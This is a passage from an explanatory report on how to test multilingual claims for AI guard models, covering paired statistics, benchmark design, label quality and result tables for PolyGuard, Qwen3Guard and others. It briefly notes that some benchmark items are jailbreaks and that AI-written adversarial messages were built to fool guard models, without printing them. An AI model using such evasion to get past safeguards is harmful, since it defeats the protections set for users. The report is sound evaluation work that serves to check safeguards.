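Recall is 93% in English and 87% in L. Only the 100 prompts with different results affect the gap. If b is the number caught only in English and c the number caught only in L, then

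gap = (b − c)/n = (80 − 20)/1,000 = 6 points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n ≈ 1 point

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from about 4 to 8 points. If the tester had treated the two languages as separate samples instead of paired ones, the interval would have been about a third wider.

The guard model clearly does worse in L, since the interval excludes zero. But if the vendor claimed that the model's performance in L was within five points of its performance in English, the test neither confirms nor refutes the claim, because the true gap could be 4.5 points or 7. If the proportions stayed the same, the tester would need about 3,700 prompts to show that the gap exceeds five points.

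A small test can also miss a real gap. If the guard model catches 8 of 100 prompts only in English and 2 only in L, the gap is again 6 points, but the interval runs from just below 0 to about 12. A vendor could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference from English" even though the guard model might be 12 points worse in L. A test confirms parity only if the top of the interval is below the margin.

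Paired tests depend on good translations, because a garbled prompt may no longer be harmful. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models rather than guard models, using 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. Translation quality explained little of the overall pattern, but severe mistranslations accounted for some of the most extreme results for single prompts. Of the 61 model configurations, 22 failed most often in English, so a tester shouldn't assume that English is the safest language.

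### Testing many languages at once

An average over many languages can hide complete failures. If a guard model has 92% recall in 45 languages and 30% in five, its average is 86%:

(45 × 92 + 5 × 30) / 50 = 85.8

A buyer who asked for an average of at least 85% would accept this guard model, even though it misses seven in ten harmful prompts in five of the languages. Recall in the worst language, reported with its confidence interval, would reveal the problem.

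When a tester looks for a model's worst language, some languages will do badly by chance. Suppose a guard model's true recall is exactly the required 85% in all 119 languages on a vendor's list. If the tester checks each language at the 5% level, accepting a 5% risk of failing a language that meets the standard, they should expect about six false alarms (119 × 0.05).

One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of languages, which makes each test much stricter but makes real failures harder to detect. Another is to use new items to retest the languages that failed. On average, fewer than one of six false alarms would fail again. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that corrects for multiple comparisons, calculates intervals and runs paired tests.

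An honest vendor can also fail by chance. A guard model that is good enough in all 119 languages and has a 99% chance of passing each test has only a 30% chance of passing all of them. One failure on a long list therefore calls for a retest before anyone accuses the vendor of making a false claim.

The gap between the best and worst languages is also larger than many readers would expect. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a system with the same 10% error rate in every language and recorded the average gap, in percentage points, that arose from chance alone:

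| Items per language | 5 languages | 10 languages | 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.7 | 12.9 | 15.5 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| 400 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 800 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

With 20 languages and 50 items in each, a gap of 15 points is no evidence of unequal treatment. Sabadin and colleagues recommend shuffling the results among the languages many times to see what gap chance would produce, then comparing it with the observed gap. They did this for the smallest Qwen3Guard model, which missed 72% of implicit hate in romanised Hindi and 15% in English. That gap is 57 points, while chance would produce about 23. The model's rate of wrongful flags varied by 9.9 points across the other ten languages, which is less than the 11.6 points chance would produce.

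If the usual error rate is 10%, a test needs about 200 items per language to have an 80% chance of detecting a language whose error rate is 10 points higher, and about 800 to detect one that is 5 points higher. These numbers apply separately to harmful and harmless items. At the larger size, testing a 119-language claim would take about 190,000 labelled items, so most buyers can test only the languages their customers use.

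### Harmless items and rare harm

A test with only harmful items can't distinguish a good guard model from one that flags everything, since both have high recall. A test with too few harmless items has nearly the same problem. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces RabakBench, a Singaporean benchmark in which 76.6% of the items are unsafe. A program that flagged every item would get an F1 of 87, higher than the average of any of the 13 guard models tested in the paper.

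Testing only on harmless items is just as misleading. Sabadin and colleagues tested a simple word list that had no false positives in romanised Hindi. Its Hindi entries were in Devanagari script, so it matched nothing and missed all of the implicit hate. Accuracy, the share of all items judged correctly, can hide the same failure. *SingGuard* reports this for several guard models that flagged little outside English.

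A guard model's false positive rate also depends on which harmless items the test includes. Sabadin and colleagues used look-alikes, such as posts that quote hate speech to condemn it, and the PolyGuard guard model wrongly flagged 57% to 69% of them, depending on the language. It would presumably flag a far smaller share of ordinary messages. A tester needs both kinds and should report the results separately, because ordinary messages show how often the model will wrongly flag users in normal use, while look-alikes show whether it can tell harmful content from harmless content that resembles it.

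Precision from a test rarely carries over to a live service, where harm is much rarer. If h is the share of prompts that are harmful, then

precision = h × recall / (h × recall + (1 − h) × false positive rate)

A guard model with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate has 95% precision on a test in which half the items are harmful. In a service where one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the same model would correctly flag 90 of every 100,000 prompts and wrongly flag 4,995, so its precision would be below 2%. The bank in Istanbul should therefore take recall and the false positive rate from the test and use them with its own estimate of h to calculate precision. It also shouldn't compare precision or F1 between languages if the test sets contain different shares of harmful items.

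### One threshold, different effects

A guard model may give systematically higher scores in one language than in another, so the same threshold can be strict in one and lax in the other. Sabadin and colleagues found this in an open toxicity classifier with a default threshold of 0.5. Its typical score for harmless look-alikes was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At the default threshold, it wrongly flagged 42% of the French look-alikes and 58% of the Portuguese ones, and missed 54% of implicit hate in French and 25% in Portuguese.

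Setting a separate threshold for each language helps only if the guard model ranks harmful items above harmless ones. A tester can check this with the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. The toxicity classifier's AUC was 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese, so new thresholds would mostly have exchanged missed harmful items for false alarms, or the reverse. PolyGuard had an AUC of 0.87 in English but 0.59 in Arabic, and no Arabic threshold could make up that difference.

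Some guard models leave almost no room to adjust their thresholds. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from one model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, were practically zero or one. With the false positive rate limited to 1%, the model kept about a tenth of its recall. An operator who needs different thresholds for Turkish and English should check the distribution of scores before buying.

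### Checking the labels

Wrong labels can make a good guard model fail a test. If 10% of the items labelled harmful are in fact harmless, a perfect guard model will have a measured recall of 90%. If the Turkish labels have this flaw and the English labels are correct, the test will show a 10-point gap in recall even though the model performs equally well in both languages.

Native speakers are the best protection against such errors, especially if they know the dialect and the community. But they disagree too. When native speakers checked the French items that Sabadin and colleagues later used, they marked 55% of the supposedly harmless look-alikes as hateful. A guard model that flags these items may simply agree with French readers. For this reason, Sabadin and colleagues compare each system with individual native speakers instead of expecting perfection. By that standard, 51 of their 55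 combinations of system and language fell short. (All three have roles at a company that develops detection systems, but they tested none of its products and used public data.)

Testers usually report agreement between two labellers as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means two people agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. Suppose two people each label 90% of the items harmful. If they chose at random, they would agree on 82% of the items. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is much weaker agreement than the 90% figure suggests.

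Many researchers now use AI models as labellers because people who speak the right language are scarce and expensive. The evidence on whether this works outside English is mixed:

- *Safety judgments.* Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's judgments of AI responses with those of human evaluators and found a kappa of 0.80 to 0.83. Chua and colleagues got 0.68 to 0.72 for the three AI models that labelled RabakBench.
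- *Other tasks.* In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, AI models agreed with people about equally well in high- and low-resource languages. But *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, cites a study with an average kappa of 0.49 when the AI compared two answers and 0.31 when it scored one directly. In direct scoring, agreement was especially low in Bengali and Odia.
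- *Consistency.* *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave AI models the same content in different languages. Even the most consistent one reached a kappa of only 0.54 between its own judgments.

Safety may be easier to judge than general quality, since it is often obvious whether a response refuses a harmful request. Still, Zhang and colleagues had people check only 30 responses per language. Native speakers checked Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the evaluators relied on Google Translate for the other languages except English. If an AI labeller is right about 28 of 30 responses, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 79% to 98%. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) points out that an AI judge can be consistently wrong, so consistency between languages isn't enough to show that its labels are accurate either.

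A check in one language may not hold in another. For UbuntuGuard, native speakers reviewed 20 translations each in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo. The researchers used the results to set a minimum quality score, which they also applied to the remaining languages, including Zulu and Ewe. They acknowledge that it may not suit all of them.

### A procedure for buyers and auditors

The steps below draw partly on *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore. The guide mainly covers measuring what AI models can do and leaves out tests of safeguards, but much of its advice also applies to guard models.

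1. Write down the claim before testing. State the language, dialect and script, whether the guard model will judge prompts or responses, the content policy, and the values of r, f and m. Also state which results would confirm or refute the claim.
2. Decide how many items to use. For each language, 200 harmful and 200 harmless items can reveal a large shortfall, and 800 of each a moderate one. Count translations or variants of the same item as one situation.
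3. Have native speakers write the items, or at least check them. Include ordinary harmless messages and look-alikes, as well as romanised and code-switched text if customers use it. For a parity claim, prepare matching items in English.
4. Ask at least two native speakers to label each item without seeing the guard model's verdict. Report their kappa and how they settled disagreements. If an AI model does some of the labelling, check a sample of its labels in every language.
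5. Set aside the items for the final test. Use other items to choose thresholds or fix technical problems, since a threshold chosen on the final items will look better than it is.
6. Record the product's version, tier, region, threshold and language settings, along with the date. A trial run with a few items can catch mistakes such as testing Turkish on the default tier of Bedrock Guardrails, which doesn't cover it.
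7. Run all the items with the same settings and save every score and verdict. AI models can give different outputs for the same input even with randomness turned down to zero, so run some items several times. Repeated runs don't count as extra items.
8. Calculate recall and the false positive rate for each language, with Wilson intervals, and use the paired method for gaps with English. Report the worst language as well as the average, and retest surprising failures on new items.
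9. Classify each claim as confirmed, refuted or undecided. Then have a native speaker read a sample of the errors, because some may turn out to be bad translations or wrong labels.
10. Keep the final test items private, since a vendor that trains on them can raise its score without improving the product. When testing a cloud service, get the vendor's agreement not to store the items or use them for training. NIST's approach is to run developers' models on hidden data in a closed environment, as NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes.
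11. Repeat the test when the vendor changes the guard model, and replace some of the items regularly, because slang and slurs change.

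## Tests on translated benchmarks

Most multilingual tests of guard models use a parallel benchmark, which has the same items in every language. Researchers usually translate labeled English items and copy each label to the translations. If a guard model flags a request for bomb-making instructions in English but passes it in Thai, the language is the most likely cause, because the request and the correct label are the same. If the Thai test set had been written separately, its items might have been harder.

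Translation can also turn one labelled set of English conversations into a test in 17 languages without anyone having to write or label a Czech item. The share of harmful items stays the same in every language, which makes F1 scores comparable between languages.

### How the two main benchmarks work

Kumar and colleagues built PolyGuardPrompts from the test set of WildGuardMix, an English dataset of conversations with AI models. They used GPT-4o to translate the test set into 16 languages, criticise each translation and then revise it. Ten of these languages are European, and the others are Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Thai. With the English originals included, the benchmark has 1,725 conversations in each of 17 languages, or 29,325 items. All the labels come from the English originals.

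RTP-LX, which Adrian de Wynter and colleagues published in 2024, uses human translations of toxic English prompts instead. It also includes items specific to each language's culture, which translation from English would have missed, so the benchmark is only partly parallel across languages.

The two benchmarks also cover different harms. RTP-LX consists mainly of insults, slurs and identity attacks. Lenin and colleagues left it out of their evaluation of HaloGuard 2.0 because their policy treats a rude response as safe if it gives no harmful help. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the toxicity classifier Perspective API had an F1 of 97.1 on RTP-LX in English, but no more than 34 on the English part of XSafety, a set of prompts meant to draw unsafe answers out of AI models. A high RTP-LX score is evidence that a guard model detects abusive language, but not that it detects requests for weapons.

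### English scores and Arabic scores

The Qwen team ran several guard models on RTP-LX prompts. WildGuard, trained mainly on English data, scored an F1 of 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. PolyGuard, which Kumar and colleagues released with their benchmark, scored 91.2 in English and 84.9 in Arabic, so an operator who looked only at the English scores would have chosen WildGuard.

Because precision can't exceed 100%, recall must be at least F1 / (2 − F1), with F1 written as a fraction. WildGuard therefore caught at least 88% of the harmful English prompts. In Arabic, it caught only 9% to 11% of them if at least half of its flags were correct.

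WildGuard's developers don't present it as multilingual, so this does not refute a language claim. Three other guard models in the comparison come with multilingual claims: PolyGuard (17 languages, including Arabic), Llama Guard 3 (eight) and Qwen3Guard (119). PolyGuard's Arabic result supports its claim, but an F1 of 84.9 on this test is weaker evidence than it seems.

The problem is the large share of harmful items in RTP-LX, which *SingGuard* makes it possible to calculate. It gives accuracy, precision and recall for many guard models, averaged over the languages. If h is the share of harmful items, then

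1 − accuracy = h × (1 − recall) + (1 − h) × false positive rate

(1 − h) × false positive rate = h × recall × (1 − precision) / precision

These two equations give h and the false positive rate. The figures for WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 give the same h, as they should, at about 43% for PolyGuardPrompts prompts and 75% for RTP-LX prompts. The table shows the paper's reported recall and the false positive rates calculated from it, in percent.

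| Guard model | PolyGuardPrompts: recall | False positive rate | RTP-LX: recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 64 | 2 | 39 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 58 | 2 | 29 | 4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 75 | 3 | 35 | 3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 87 | 9 | 83 | 29 |
| Granite Guardian | 79 | 15 | 93 | 61 |
| SingGuard 8B | 89 | 10 | 86 | 19 |

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 rarely flag harmless prompts, so nearly all of their errors are harmful prompts they miss. The guard models with high recall on RTP-LX also flag many harmless prompts, and IBM's Granite Guardian flags more than half of them.

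A high F1 score on RTP-LX can hide a high false positive rate. Three-quarters of the prompts are harmful, so a program that flagged every prompt would score 86.0. Qwen3Guard in strict mode scored only slightly higher, at 86.4, as did Granite Guardian, at 87.5. PolyGuard scored 84.9 in Arabic, which is slightly lower than flagging everything would score if the Arabic prompts have the same share of harmful content. PolyGuard may still be a good Arabic classifier, but its false positive rate is needed to confirm that.

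The response half of RTP-LX is worse, since about 95% of its responses are harmful. Granite Guardian had the highest F1 there, 97.3, and judging by its figures, it flagged nearly every response. Flagging everything would score much lower on PolyGuardPrompts, with an F1 of about 60 on prompts and 28 on responses.

### PolyGuard against other guard models

On PolyGuardPrompts, the best-scoring of the three PolyGuard models, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, had an average F1 across languages of 87.1 for prompts and 74.1 for responses. Llama Guard 3 had 68.0 and 65.7. Kumar and colleagues also used benchmarks built by others. The table gives F1 on two of them, MultiJail and XSafety, in English and in the other languages combined.

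| Guard model | MultiJail: English | Other languages | XSafety: English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5 7B) | 93.9 | 86.4 | 72.1 | 35.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.9 | 78.1 | 60.8 | 25.7 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 82.6 | 66.9 | 58.0 | 22.5 |
| DuoGuard | 89.2 | 41.8 | 61.2 | 26.0 |

DuoGuard shows why claims of multilingual coverage need checking. Its developers call it a multilingual guard model, but they evaluated it in only four languages, all of which have plenty of data. On MultiJail, it scored nearly as high as PolyGuard in English but less than half as high as PolyGuard in the other languages.

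The size of the gap also depends on the benchmark. PolyGuard's F1 was 7.5 points lower outside English on MultiJail and 36.8 points lower on XSafety. All four guard models, including the one with the most multilingual training, lost more than half of their English score on XSafety, so part of the drop may come from the test itself. GPT-4o labeled the prompts in both benchmarks because some of them are harmless in themselves. If it labeled a smaller share of XSafety prompts as harmful in other languages than in English, F1 would be lower outside English even for a guard model that worked equally well in every language.

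### Misses and false alarms in 17 languages

HaloGuard 2.0 has the most detailed results by language. Lenin and colleagues report both kinds of error for the multilingual version on PolyGuardPrompts responses (in percent, with F1 in the last column):

| Language | Miss rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6 | 4.7 | 87.1 |
| Ten other European languages | 5.8 | 5.2 | 85.5 |
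| Arabic | 7.4 | 6.2 | 82.7 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 7.5 | 6.0 | 83.1 |
| Thai | 12.0 | 10.0 | 73.9 |
| Hindi | 22.2 | 12.8 | 64.2 |

Each language has about 284 harmful responses, so the guard model missed roughly 63 in Hindi and 13 in English. The 95% Wilson intervals for the miss rates are 18% to 27% in Hindi and 3% to 8% in English, too far apart for chance to explain the gap. English differs from each of the other European languages by only three or four responses, which could easily be chance. Spanish scored higher than English, at 88.4.

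HaloGuard 2.0 also shows that a guard model can miss many harmful responses even after training on a large multilingual dataset. Lenin and colleagues first trained the model on about 1.06 million labelled conversations from PolyGuardMix, the 17-language training set that accompanies PolyGuardPrompts. At that stage, it missed 31.7% of harmful responses, wrongly flagged 8.3% of harmless ones, and had an F1 of 64.9.

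They then generated new training examples from the model's own failures on PolyGuardPrompts and averaged the retrained model with the original. The miss rate fell to 7.5% and the false positive rate to 6.1%, while F1 rose to 83.1. Part of this gain may be specific to the benchmark.

### Nine languages of Southeast Asia

PolyGuardPrompts includes only one Southeast Asian language, Thai. *SEALGuard* (Shan and Yang, 2025) tested existing guard models on nine languages used in the region: Burmese, Chinese, Indonesian, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, an English dataset, and were translated with Google Translate. Including the English originals, this part of the test has 80,601 unsafe prompts, or about 8,060 distinct prompts, each in ten languages. The table shows recall in percent.

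| Guard model | English | Nine other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.8 | 49.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 45 | 45 |
| OpenAI moderation | 59.7 | 29.4 |

OpenAI's service and the larger Llama Guard were nearly equal in English. In the other nine languages, OpenAI's service lost half its recall and Llama Guard lost about a sixth. The nine include Indonesian, which Meta doesn't list for Llama Guard 3, so the average across them can't refute Meta's claim.

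A test of parity also needs harmless items, as the results for the smaller Llama Guard show. Its recall was the same in English and in the other languages, so it would pass a parity test based on recall alone. On the full test, which also includes harmless prompts and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety measures), only 36% of its flags were correct. Harmful prompts make up 36% of that test, so flagging 45% of the items at random would have done equally well. A result this poor may also mean that something went wrong in the setup.

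For the other two, more than 90% of flags were correct, which implies false positive rates of roughly 1% to 3%. These rates are reassuring only for simple requests, because all the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. In *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), PolyGuard flagged 0.55% of the Alpaca prompts but 15.0% of harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

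The labels may partly explain the surprisingly low recall in English, which was below 60%. Annotators labelled each question in BeaverTails together with its answer, so some of the "unsafe" prompts may be harmless questions that got a harmful answer. Such labels would lower recall in every language, so they can't explain why OpenAI's service did so much worse outside English.

### What translation does to harm

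Translation can change how harmful a prompt is. A translator may soften it, for example by replacing a slur with the neutral name of a group. A literal translation may garble it, turning "Where can I buy smack?", a question about heroin, into a question about buying a slap. Translation can also make a harmless prompt sound harmful. "How do I kill a process?" is a computing question, but it may come out with the verb for killing a person.

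The label stays the same in each case, so correctly passing the question about buying a slap is scored as a miss, and flagging the violent version of the computing question is scored as a false positive. Both make the guard model look worse than it is. Translation can also make a guard model look better than it is by turning a veiled threat into an open one that is easier to catch.

*SingGuard* addressed the same concern in its training data by rechecking each translated example and dropping those whose apparent intent no longer matched the label. Doing this to a benchmark would remove mislabeled items, but might also remove the subtle items that a test most needs.

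Responses are harder to translate than prompts because they are longer. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-4o to grade the two translation models they used for PolyGuard's training data. For French, the better model translated 87% of the prompts entirely correctly but only 28% of the responses. It translated just 5% of the responses really badly. These grades don't apply to PolyGuardPrompts, which GPT-4o translated.

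Kumar and colleagues checked the translations directly by hiring people online to assess 50 items per language, drawn from both the training and the test data. They rated translation quality at 81 out of 100 on average, ranging from 76 for Japanese to 85 for Hindi. The raters also judged whether each item was harmful in English and in translation. Agreement between the two sets of judgments, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement), averaged 0.94. It was 0.96 for Hindi, which corresponds to about one changed verdict in 50 items, and 0.76 for Japanese, which corresponds to about six.

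Translation is therefore unlikely to explain HaloGuard 2.0's poor results in Hindi. To account for the whole gap with English, it would have had to make about 18% of the harmful Hindi responses harmless, but only one verdict in 50 changed (2%, with a 95% interval reaching about 10%). Hindi also had the best translation rating of the 16 languages, and Japanese, which had the worst, still had an F1 of 83.4.

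But the check has weaknesses. The same raters judged the English and translated versions of each item, which probably made matching verdicts more likely. Raters had to be fluent in the language but did not have to be native speakers. The languages included Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Thai, but only 10 of the 191 raters described themselves as Asian, so many of those who checked these languages were probably not native speakers.

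### Labels carried over from English

The raters often disagreed about what was harmful. Agreement between them (alpha) was only 0.33 to 0.48 for the translated items, depending on the language, and about the same for the English originals, so translation wasn't the main source of disagreement. The raters had different ideas of harm, which a single label per item doesn't show.

Some of the English labels are wrong. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors that an earlier version of their English guard model made on benchmarks. They blamed 19.4% of the errors on wrong labels and 18.1% on differences between their policy and the benchmark's, with some overlap. The benchmarks they used for the English model include the test set of WildGuardMix, the source of PolyGuardPrompts. When a benchmark copies a wrong English label into 16 more languages, a guard model that judges the item correctly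 in every language is marked wrong 17 times.

Such mistakes lower the scores in all languages by similar amounts, so they distort the gap between languages less than they distort the scores themselves. Differences in local norms are a more serious problem for testing a claim of multilingual coverage. A joke about the king is harmless in most English conversations but can be a crime in Thailand, and a label copied from English can't reflect that.

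### Training and test data from the same source

PolyGuard's training and test data are closely related. Its training set, PolyGuardMix, is mostly translated from the training split of WildGuardMix, and its test set, PolyGuardPrompts, is translated from the test split. The two sets contain different items but share a style, mix of topics and labelling method.

Kumar and colleagues measured how much this matters. Besides 1.47 million translated examples, PolyGuardMix has 0.43 million natural ones from real multilingual conversations with chatbots. They trained the Qwen2.5 7B version of PolyGuard on each kind alone and on both together:

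| Training data | PolyGuardPrompts (F1) | Other multilingual benchmarks (F1) | Eight toxicity and safety datasets (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
| Natural conversations only | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3 |

The translations added 20 points on PolyGuardPrompts and nothing on the other benchmarks. If two vendors sold these two models and published only their PolyGuardPrompts scores, a buyer would think one was far better, even though they performed about equally well on the other benchmarks. Some of the 20 points may come from the amount and content of the translated data rather than from translation itself. The natural data is smaller, and its most common harms are sexual, while the most common in WildGuardMix are crime and hate.

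The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 had probably adapted to PolyGuardPrompts, because it had trained on PolyGuardMix and on examples modelled on its own PolyGuardPrompts failures. The benchmark's English items are nearly the same as the test part of WildGuardMix, which Lenin and colleagues used to evaluate their separate English model. That model missed 30.1% of the harmful responses and had an F1 of 71.9, while the best competitor they list scored 80.7. The multilingual version is no larger than the English one, but it scored 87.1 on the English items. Lenin and colleagues verified that no conversation from the benchmark appears in PolyGuardMix, but this rules out only direct copying.

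Shan and Yang's own guard model, SEALGuard, is the most extreme case. They trained it on 5% of their benchmark and tested it on 90%, keeping all translations of a prompt on the same side of the split. It caught 97% of the harmful prompts, and 99% of its flags were correct. The underlying language model caught 15% before this training. All the harmless prompts came from Alpaca and all the harmful ones from other datasets, so SEALGuard could have scored well by learning to recognise Alpaca's style. Shan and Yang acknowledge that the results may not hold on other datasets.

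Shared sources can also exaggerate a language gap. WildGuard's developers trained it on the English version of WildGuardMix, so on PolyGuardPrompts it has an advantage in English that it lacks in the other 16 languages.

### How far the scores can be trusted

Published scores for the same guard model on the same benchmark can differ widely. On RTP-LX responses, Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode has an F1 of 96.2 in *SingGuard* and 79.3 in *PGuard*. On PolyGuardPrompts responses, WildGuard has an F1 of 50.5 in *SingGuard* and 64.9 in *PGuard*. Part of the RTP-LX difference may come from the choice of languages, since *PGuard* covers only 12. Buyers should compare guard models only within a single paper, where the test conditions are the same.

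The rankings differ less between the two papers than the scores do. On PolyGuardPrompts prompts, both papers place Qwen3Guard more than ten points ahead of WildGuard, which fits the difference in their multilingual training.

The biggest limit of translated benchmarks is their choice of languages. Kumar and colleagues say they left out low-resource languages because no translation models were good enough. A language that software translates badly is also likely to have little safety data, so translated benchmarks tend to be missing for the languages where a vendor's claim is most doubtful. Shan and Yang did include Lao, Khmer and Burmese, but they relied on Google Translate and report no human check of the translations.

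A clear failure on a translated benchmark is stronger evidence than a pass. The items are in standard language and resemble the translated data used to train PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard and NVIDIA's guard models. A guard model that misses a fifth of the harmful responses under these favourable conditions is unlikely to do better with the slang, spelling and local references of real Hindi conversations. A model that catches 95% of them can handle English conversations translated into Hindi, but that is only part of what a Hindi speaker would expect when a vendor claims Hindi support.

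## Tests built from local language and situations

A locally written benchmark starts from text or situations from speakers of the language. It can include things that a translated benchmark lacks because no English speaker would have written them. In Singapore, for example, "ceca" is the abbreviation of a trade agreement with India and also a slur for Indian people. "Sabo" comes from "sabotage" but often means playing a prank on a friend. A guard model trained only on standard English might allow the slur and flag the prank.

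Crimes can be local too. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), which presents a Bengali benchmark for AI models, lists harms specific to Bangladesh, including fraud on the payment service bKash, hundi (money transfers outside the banking system) and the adulteration of food with formalin, a toxic preservative. An earlier benchmark for Indian languages has about 500 Bengali prompts but omits these harms because its topics come from India. The same language can therefore need different tests in different countries.

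### How many benchmarks are local

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks, 27 of safety and 10 of general abilities. Only eight consist entirely of native text. Another 25 combine sources, such as native text and translations, and the remaining four are fully translated or fully AI-generated.

Mustafa and Wu scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine features. The 27 safety benchmarks scored lowest on dialects and code-switching, where 18 received a zero.

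| Feature | Average for the 27 safety benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Results reported for each language | 1.44 |
| Native text | 1.07 |
| Measurement of false positives | 0.93 |
| Locally derived harm categories | 0.81 |
| Dialects and code-switching | 0.44 |

These scores are only a rough guide. When the second author rescored 12 of the benchmarks without seeing the original scores, 51% of the new scores matched the originals exactly.

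Local harm categories matter because a guard model can't do well on a harm its policy leaves out. Mustafa and Wu give the example of IndoSafety, a benchmark with seven categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and distortions of Pancasila, the state philosophy. Neither Llama Guard's categories nor the widely used MLCommons list includes any of the seven.

Building a test from text originally written in each language takes a lot of work and doesn't guarantee a good test. AfriHate, a hate speech dataset in 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions, yet some of its languages have fewer than 200 examples of hate speech. AraSafe, an Arabic benchmark, had writers from eight countries, but about two-thirds of its contributors came from Egypt.

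Label quality can also matter more than the amount of data in a language. In a series of hate speech competitions, the best system scored an F1 of 85 in Bodo, a lower-resource language of India, and 81 in English. The labellers agreed much more often in Bodo, so its test set probably contained fewer doubtful items.

### Adapting English data to other cultures

Joshi and colleagues at NVIDIA tried a cheaper approach for the company's guard model. They used one language model to pick out the culturally specific items in an English safety dataset and a second to rewrite those items, still in English, for each target culture. For India, a request for a joke about Jews became a request for a joke about Sardars, a term for Sikh men. Four AI models relabelled the results, and Google Translate converted them into the target language.

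Joshi and colleagues kept an adapted item only if its new label matched the label of the English original. The pipeline would therefore discard a joke that was harmless in the United States but a crime in Thailand, which is exactly the kind of case the method is meant for. They also kept the dataset's original harm categories. The rewriting model sometimes made only superficial changes or returned the text unchanged.

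Culturally adapting the training data raised the guard model's average F1 over eight tests from 81.7 to 82.8. The largest gain, 4.0 points, was on the prompts of PolyGuardPrompts, a plain translation from English. The gain was 0.7 points for prompts and 0.1 for responses on the test set that Joshi and colleagues had adapted in the same way as the training data. The adapted items may therefore have helped mainly by adding variety to the training data.

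*IndicGuard* is further removed from native text because it uses Google Translate to translate NVIDIA's culturally adapted Hindi items into nine other languages, including Tamil and Urdu. A Tamil item about local culture may have started as an American item that was rewritten for India in English, then translated into Hindi and then into Tamil. IndicGuard's test set comes from the same process, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a guard model recognises harms specific to Tamil speakers.

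### RabakBench and Singlish

RabakBench is the most detailed local test of commercial guard models. Chua and colleagues, who work at Singapore's government technology agency and a local university, built it around Singlish, an English-based creole with words from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. They worked in three stages:

1. *Collecting text.* They took comments from local web forums and used templates to turn some of them into requests to an AI. They also had an AI model write Singlish messages designed to fool five guard models, while another AI model criticised its attempts. A person removed messages that made no sense. These adversarial messages make up 293 of the 1,341 items.
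2. *Labelling.* Six people fluent in Singlish labelled 50 examples. The team compared six AI models with this panel, checking whether each AI model agreed with the rest of the panel at least as well as each person did. The best three labelled the whole dataset by majority vote.
3. *Translation.* GPT-4o mini translated every item into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, using examples that local language professionals had chosen or written. The labels carried over from Singlish.

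Only the Singlish part is therefore native. The Chinese, Malay and Tamil parts contain Singaporean situations, but they are translations with the usual weaknesses.

The table shows the average F1 of 13 guard models over the four languages, and which of them the adversarial messages targeted. (LionGuard, the fifth target, isn't among the 13.)

| Guard model | Average F1 | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 82.3 | No |
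| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | No |
| Google Model Armor | 69.5 | No |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.2 | Yes |
| Llama Guard 4 | 63.6 | No |
| PolyGuard 0.5B | 51.6 | No |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.4 | Yes |
| OpenAI moderation | 51.1 | Yes |
| WildGuard | 47.3 | No |
| DuoGuard 0.5B | 45.0 | No |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 31.7 | No |
| Perspective API | 28.4 | No |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 21.5 | Yes |

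The averages hide large differences between languages:

| Guard model | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
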